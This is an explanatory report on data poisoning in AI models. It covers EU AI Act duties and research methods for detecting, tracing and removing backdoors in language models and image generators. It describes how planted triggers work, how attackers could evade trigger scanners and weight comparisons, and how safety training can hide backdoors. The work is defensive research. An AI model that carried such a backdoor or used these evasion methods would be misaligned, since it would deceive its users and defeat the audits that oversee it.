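The EU's AI Act is binding, but its most relevant rules for poisoning, Articles 10 and 15, do not apply yet. They cover high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or education. Article 10 requires developers to manage their training data properly, including its origin, collection, labelling and cleaning, and to make it as free of errors as possible for its purpose. Article 15 mentions data poisoning by name and requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to it. Neither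 article specifies hashes or signatures.

These duties were due to start in August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2027 for those in regulated products. An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. It gives the late preparation of technical standards as one reason. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

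Article 53 of the *EU AI Act* covers general-purpose models, which can include large image generators as well as language models. Developers must keep technical documentation that includes information about the training data, publish a summary of the content used for training, and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Under Article 113, these duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027. The law firm Steptoe confirms in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* that the amendments did not suspend or delay these duties.

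A public summary of training data could help outsiders discover that a model was trained on a dataset later found to be poisoned. It would not show whether the developer had checked the dataset's hashes, and Article 53 of the EU AI Act does not require such a check. Article 15 comes closer to requiring one, but it will apply to an ordinary image generator or chatbot only if someone uses that tool in a high-risk system.

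## Auditing trained models for poisoning

People who download a model can rarely check its training data, and even the developer may have overlooked the poisoned pairs or no longer have them. The remaining option is to examine the model itself. Ordinary malware scanners are little help because they look for malicious code in a model's files. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a backdoor is a conditional instruction the model has learned, not code, so it exists only in the weights. Ordinary quality tests seldom reveal it either.

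An auditor may want to know whether a model is poisoned, what triggers the bad behaviour, and which training pairs caused it. These questions require different evidence, so an auditor can find a hidden behaviour without finding its trigger, or find both without identifying the training pairs responsible.

### Reconstructing a trigger

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that tries to recover the trigger for a language model's backdoor. The scanner needs the model's files, but no training data, clean copy of the model or knowledge of what the backdoor does. It relies on poisoned models tending to memorise the poisoned examples.

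1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model often writes out training examples. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token.
2. It searches the outputs for fragments of text that keep recurring.
3. It places each fragment before a few ordinary prompts and scores the model's reaction.
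4. It takes the ten fragments with the lowest scores and compares the model's answers with and without each one. If any fragment changes the answers enough, the scanner flags the model.

In simplified form, the score for a fragment x is:

score(x) = γ × A(x) + δ × H(x) + ζ × B(x)

A is the model's attention to the fragment while it processes the rest of the prompt, H is the uncertainty in its prediction of each output token, and B is the log-probability of its normal answer. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each term. A real trigger should lower all three because the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, the output tokens become more predictable, and the normal answer becomes less likely.

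The researchers tested the scanner on 47 poisoned models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had planted the backdoors in 45 of these and downloaded the other two. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models trained to give a fixed reply and five of the six trained to write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%. In the five fixed-reply models it missed, the trigger either never emerged from the leaked text or did not reach the final ten.

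The scanner can detect a backdoor without finding the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger could set off backdoored models. This makes detection easier, but an attacker could train the model to respond more selectively.

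Other researchers have had less success with the method. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) ran the released scanner on four models with explicit triggers, and it flagged two. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested only the idea that a poisoned model will leak its poisoned training data. Of 512 texts sampled from a model with a backdoor about Harry Potter, one was related to the backdoor. That test used simpler sampling than the scanner does, so it is weak evidence against the full method, but it suggests that a backdoor based on a topic leaks less readily than one based on a fixed string.

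Triggers that depend on meaning are difficult for other methods too. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes a method that tries to reconstruct such triggers, for example a statement that it is a certain year. The method worked on simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Poisoning without a trigger

A trigger scanner tests a model by inserting pieces of text into prompts. It therefore has no trigger to find when the poisoned behaviour depends on the kind of task, as in PoisonForge, or appears on every prompt, as hidden logos can. When Sun and colleagues ran the scanner on 18 models with task-level poisoning, it flagged none of them. The leaked text from all 18 contained fragments of the attacker's content, but inserting those fragments into a prompt did not activate the poisoned behaviour. The median detection score was 0.14 for the poisoned models and 0.17 for clean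 ones.

Localize-and-Detect looks for the unwanted content instead of a trigger. The auditor sends prompts to the fine-tuned model and its base model. This requires a list of tasks to test and the probabilities of the five most likely tokens at each position, but not the model weights. Sun and colleagues used 141 tasks, with up to 30 prompts for each.

To narrow down the list, the base model first writes a short continuation of each prompt. Both models then read the same text, and the method compares their predictions for every next token using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

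D = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = ½(p + q)

Here p and q are the two models' probabilities for the next token, and KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. D is zero when p and q are identical. The method averages D over each task and keeps the three tasks with the highest averages.

Harmless fine-tuning also changes a model's predictions, so a high average is not evidence of poisoning. The method therefore samples 90 answers from each model on each of the three tasks. It flags the fine-tuned model and reports the task if a word or short phrase appears in at least 60% of that model's answers but in none of the base model's.

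The researchers planted all the poison themselves, in 108 versions of Llama and 108 of Qwen. The method reported the correct task for 56 of the Llama models and 61 of the Qwen models. These totals include many attacks that had barely worked. Among the 53 Llama models that produced the attacker's content in at least 60% of answers, the method reported the correct task for 45, or 85%.

It also flagged one of 30 clean models, because the phrase "make sure" kept appearing in that model's dialogue summaries. A false-alarm rate of about 3% is low for a single audit but a problem when scanning a whole model-sharing site. If one model in 100 were poisoned and the method caught 85% of those, only about one flagged model in five would be poisoned.

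Both stages are necessary. When the researchers skipped the first and tested all 141 tasks for recurring phrases, the method wrongly flagged 21 of the 30 clean models. When they stopped checking whether the base model also used the phrases, it found nearly all the poisoned models but wrongly flagged 28 of the 30 clean ones.

How well the second stage works depends heavily on the task. The table shows how many poisoned Llama models the second stage detected when the researchers specified the task to examine.

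| Poisoned task | Models | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Short poem | 36 | 31 |
| One turn of a dialogue | 36 | 28 |
| Long story | 36 | 5 |

Only three of the 36 long-story attacks had reached the 60% success rate, so the long stories are a less serious weakness than they appear. A more important limitation is that the auditor must think of the right task. When the researchers removed the poisoned task from the list, the method classified 100 of the 108 Llama models as clean. It also missed some content that the base model already used, including the word "birds" in poems. An attacker could sometimes avoid detection by varying the wording.

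Comparing predictions ranked the poisoned task in the top three for 73 of the 108 Llama models. Comparing the models' internal activity, which requires full access to them, did so for only 25 to 29, unless the auditor also had clean models fine-tuned on the same tasks.

PoisonForge left open why its attacks mostly failed when the victim updated all the weights. Sun and colleagues trained 72 more poisoned Llama models with all weights updated, and the attack succeeded on 16. All 16 were trained with the higher of two learning rates, which suggests that the low learning rate was at least partly responsible for the earlier failures. The audit identified the correct task for 15 of the 16 and raised no false alarms on 18 clean models.

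### Comparing weights before and after fine-tuning

If the auditor has the weights of both models, another option is to subtract one set from the other and examine what fine-tuning changed. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared several ways of doing this. For one matrix of weights, W, the change can be written as:

W(fine-tuned) − W(base) = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

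Each term describes one learned response. When the pattern vᵢ occurs in the model's internal activity, the model adds the direction uᵢ to it with strength σᵢ. The auditor takes the few strongest directions and estimates which words each would make the model more likely to write. The most successful version used a "lens", a matrix that approximates how the later layers change a direction before it reaches the output.

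The researchers planted five backdoors in a four-billion-parameter model and trained one of them in two ways. They then checked how high a word related to the hidden behaviour ranked among 72,558 words. The table compares the ranking from the weights with the ranking from the models' internal activity on ordinary text, using the same lens for both.

| Hidden behaviour | Trigger | Rank from weights | Rank from activity |
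|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a hateful sentence | Fixed string | 2 | 105 |
| Mentions whales | Fixed string | 1 | 2 |
| Complies with harmful requests (all weights trained) | Rare word | 7 | 3,731 |
| Complies with harmful requests (LoRA) | Rare word | 1 | 23,906 |
| Mentions whales | Questions about classical music | 4 | 40 |
| Criticises Elon Musk | Questions about him | 20 | 2,126 |

These rankings are not detection rates, because the researchers knew which words to look for. A real auditor would have to notice "whale" in a list and realise it was suspicious. A model openly fine-tuned to discuss whales would probably produce a similar list.

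The test for false alarms used control models trained on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. Most controls did not rank the target words highly, but the control for the LoRA backdoor ranked words about refusal as high as the poisoned model did. The method had therefore detected that fine-tuning changed how the model refuses requests, not that a trigger switched refusals off.

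A related method searched for the trigger by examining which words the altered weights responded to. A trigger word ranked first or second in four of the six cases, but those words also ranked high in the controls. A high rank shows only that the model learned to respond to the word, so the auditor still has to try the word in prompts and check the outputs.

Poisoned examples made up 20–50% of the training data in these tests. With a smaller, more realistic share, the strongest changes to the weights would mostly reflect legitimate training, and the backdoor might not appear among them. An attacker can also train a model to hide a backdoor from a comparison of weights or a comparison of behaviour on ordinary text. Neither evasion the researchers tried worked against both comparisons, so they recommend using both.

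### Image generators

Early audits of image generators also focused on triggers. T2IShield, a defence published in 2024, uses the cross-attention maps that link each word of a prompt to regions of the image. In a normal prompt, different words have different maps. A trigger that overrides the rest of the prompt makes the maps look alike, which T2IShield treats as a warning sign. It then searches for the word responsible and edits the model so that the word has no effect. PEPPER, a defence from 2025, instead alters the prompt to disrupt any trigger it contains.

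These methods need a prompt that contains the trigger, so they are more useful for screening users' requests than for clearing a model before release. They also miss attacks that need no trigger. For example, a model poisoned to insert a hidden logo draws it for ordinary prompts, and no single word dominates the attention maps. An auditor might do better to borrow the idea behind Localize-and-Detect and look for objects that recur in the fine-tuned model's images but not in the base model's.

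A backdoor can also degrade a model's output on prompts that do not contain its trigger. In *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, Chen and Zhu (2026) studied attacks on the text encoder, including one that trained the encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 so that a trigger made the model produce black-and-white pictures. The attacked model sometimes produced colour pictures when users explicitly asked for black and white.

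Chen and Zhu measured the change in a prompt's meaning, x, as:

drift(x) = 1 − cos( f(x), f′(x) )

Here f and f′ are the clean and poisoned encoders. The cosine is 1 when their outputs point in the same direction, so a prompt whose encoding is unchanged has a drift of zero. On average, prompts about black-and-white pictures drifted 9.4 times as far as unrelated ones. The ratio was 3.2 for a backdoor that produced blurry pictures, but only 1.5 for one that produced dogs.

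The pictures themselves also matched black-and-white prompts less well, with some CLIP scores falling by about a third. For the dog backdoor, related and unrelated prompts did not differ significantly overall, so the evidence for wider damage is strong for styles but not for objects. Chen and Zhu also found drift after training a model on 100 mismatched pictures of pets to imitate Nightshade. This is less surprising because Nightshade's effect is known to spread to related words.

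The researchers argue that erasing a trigger, as T2IShield does, would leave this drift in place. This is plausible because the edit changes how the model handles one word and leaves the rest of the encoder alone, but they did not measure drift after such an edit. Measuring drift requires a clean copy of the encoder. The study also gives no cut-off for calling a model poisoned, so it has no detection or false-alarm rate. The researchers had themselves poisoned the models they tested.

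### Tracing an output to training pairs

Once an auditor has found a suspicious output, influence estimates can help to identify the training pairs behind it. They approximate how the output's loss would change if the developer removed one pair and retrained the model:

change in loss ≈ (1/N) × ∇L(z*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is the training pair, z* is the prompt with the suspicious output, and N is the number of training pairs. Each ∇L describes how a loss changes with the weights, and H describes how the slope of the average training loss changes with them. A large positive result means removing the pair would make the suspicious output less likely, so the auditor should inspect that pair first.

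The calculation requires a lot of memory and computation. For a model with seven billion parameters, H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store, and the auditor also needs a gradient for every pair under suspicion. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used an approximation of H to estimate influence in language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The study investigated how models generalise and did not look for poison, so it shows that estimating influence is possible at that scale but not that doing so would find an attacker's pairs.

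Poisoning is a difficult case for the formula. If 250 poisoned examples teach the same behaviour, removing one may change almost nothing because the other 249 remain. If the model already gives the attacker's output with near certainty, the gradient of that output's loss is close to zero, so every estimate is small. The ranking of the pairs may still be useful, but one pair is unlikely to stand out as the cause.

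If the training data is available, developers can use leaked text to trace poison with less computation. Bullwinkel and colleagues collected 6,120 outputs from 12 poisoned models and matched each one to the most similar training example. Among the close matches, the examples that came up most often all contained the trigger. Similarity does not prove that an example caused the behaviour, but it can help a developer decide where to start looking. The researchers had planted the poison themselves, as in most of their tests.

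### Repairing a poisoned model

The most direct repair is to remove the poisoned pairs and retrain from a copy of the model saved before it was trained on them. This is practical for a small fine-tuning set but very expensive for a model trained from scratch. The developer may not have to find every pair. In Souly and colleagues' pretraining tests, 250 poisoned documents worked reliably and 100 did not, so removing 150 of the 250 would probably have made that attack unreliable. Many of the filters described earlier would catch fewer than that.

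Further training on clean data takes fewer resources, but the earlier results on persistence suggest that it works best when the new data counters the behaviour the attacker implanted. Kim and Lee tested it on the models they had poisoned, using 128 clean examples, few enough to check by hand. They also tested mixing, which replaces half of the poisoned model's weights with those of a clean model before the same fine-tuning. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B was abusive when its prompt contained the trigger.

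| Trigger | No repair | Clean fine-tuning | Mixing with a clean model | Defensive poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 48.6% | 30.7% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Sentence structure | 87.6% | 79.8% | 59.6% | 0% |
| Fixed sentence | 82.1% | 69.3% | 2.3% | 0% |
| A language model's writing style | 60.6% | 7.3% | 0% | 0% |

Clean fine-tuning worked only against the backdoor triggered by a writing style, possibly because ordinary instructions are sometimes written in a similar style, so the clean examples taught the model to respond normally to text similar to the trigger.

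Defensive poisoning, in which the developer plants extra backdoors and then trains the model to ignore them, worked best against the attacks. The developer has to add its four triggers, each to 1% of the data, during the original instruction tuning. Developers therefore use it as a precaution, without knowing whether the data is poisoned, and someone who downloads a finished model cannot use it in this form. It also reduced ordinary performance more than mixing did. Qwen3-8B handled 77–81% of normal instructions properly after defensive poisoning, compared with 85–88% after mixing. But mixing requires a clean model with the same design, and it failed against the trigger based on sentence structure.

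In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues adapt the idea to a model that is already compromised. They inject known backdoors, which draws the unknown one into the same region of the model's internal activity, and then fine-tune the model to answer normally. This would suit people who download models from strangers, since they would not need to repeat the original training.

Unlearning aims to remove a behaviour without retraining the whole model, for example by raising the loss on known poisoned pairs. The developer must first find some of those pairs or the trigger. Zhai and colleagues removed their own backdoor, which suggests that such targeted training can work when the trigger is known. Guessing the trigger is riskier because, as Bullwinkel and colleagues note, *Sleeper Agents* found that training a model to behave well on prompts designed to elicit bad behaviour made its backdoors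 harder to detect.

Developers could also try to disable the part of a model's internal activity that carries the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) tested this on models with one billion and eight billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the language of the answer. Disabling other features, in the main stream of information between layers, suppressed the change of language. A developer who disabled the feature that best detected the trigger might therefore leave the backdoor working.
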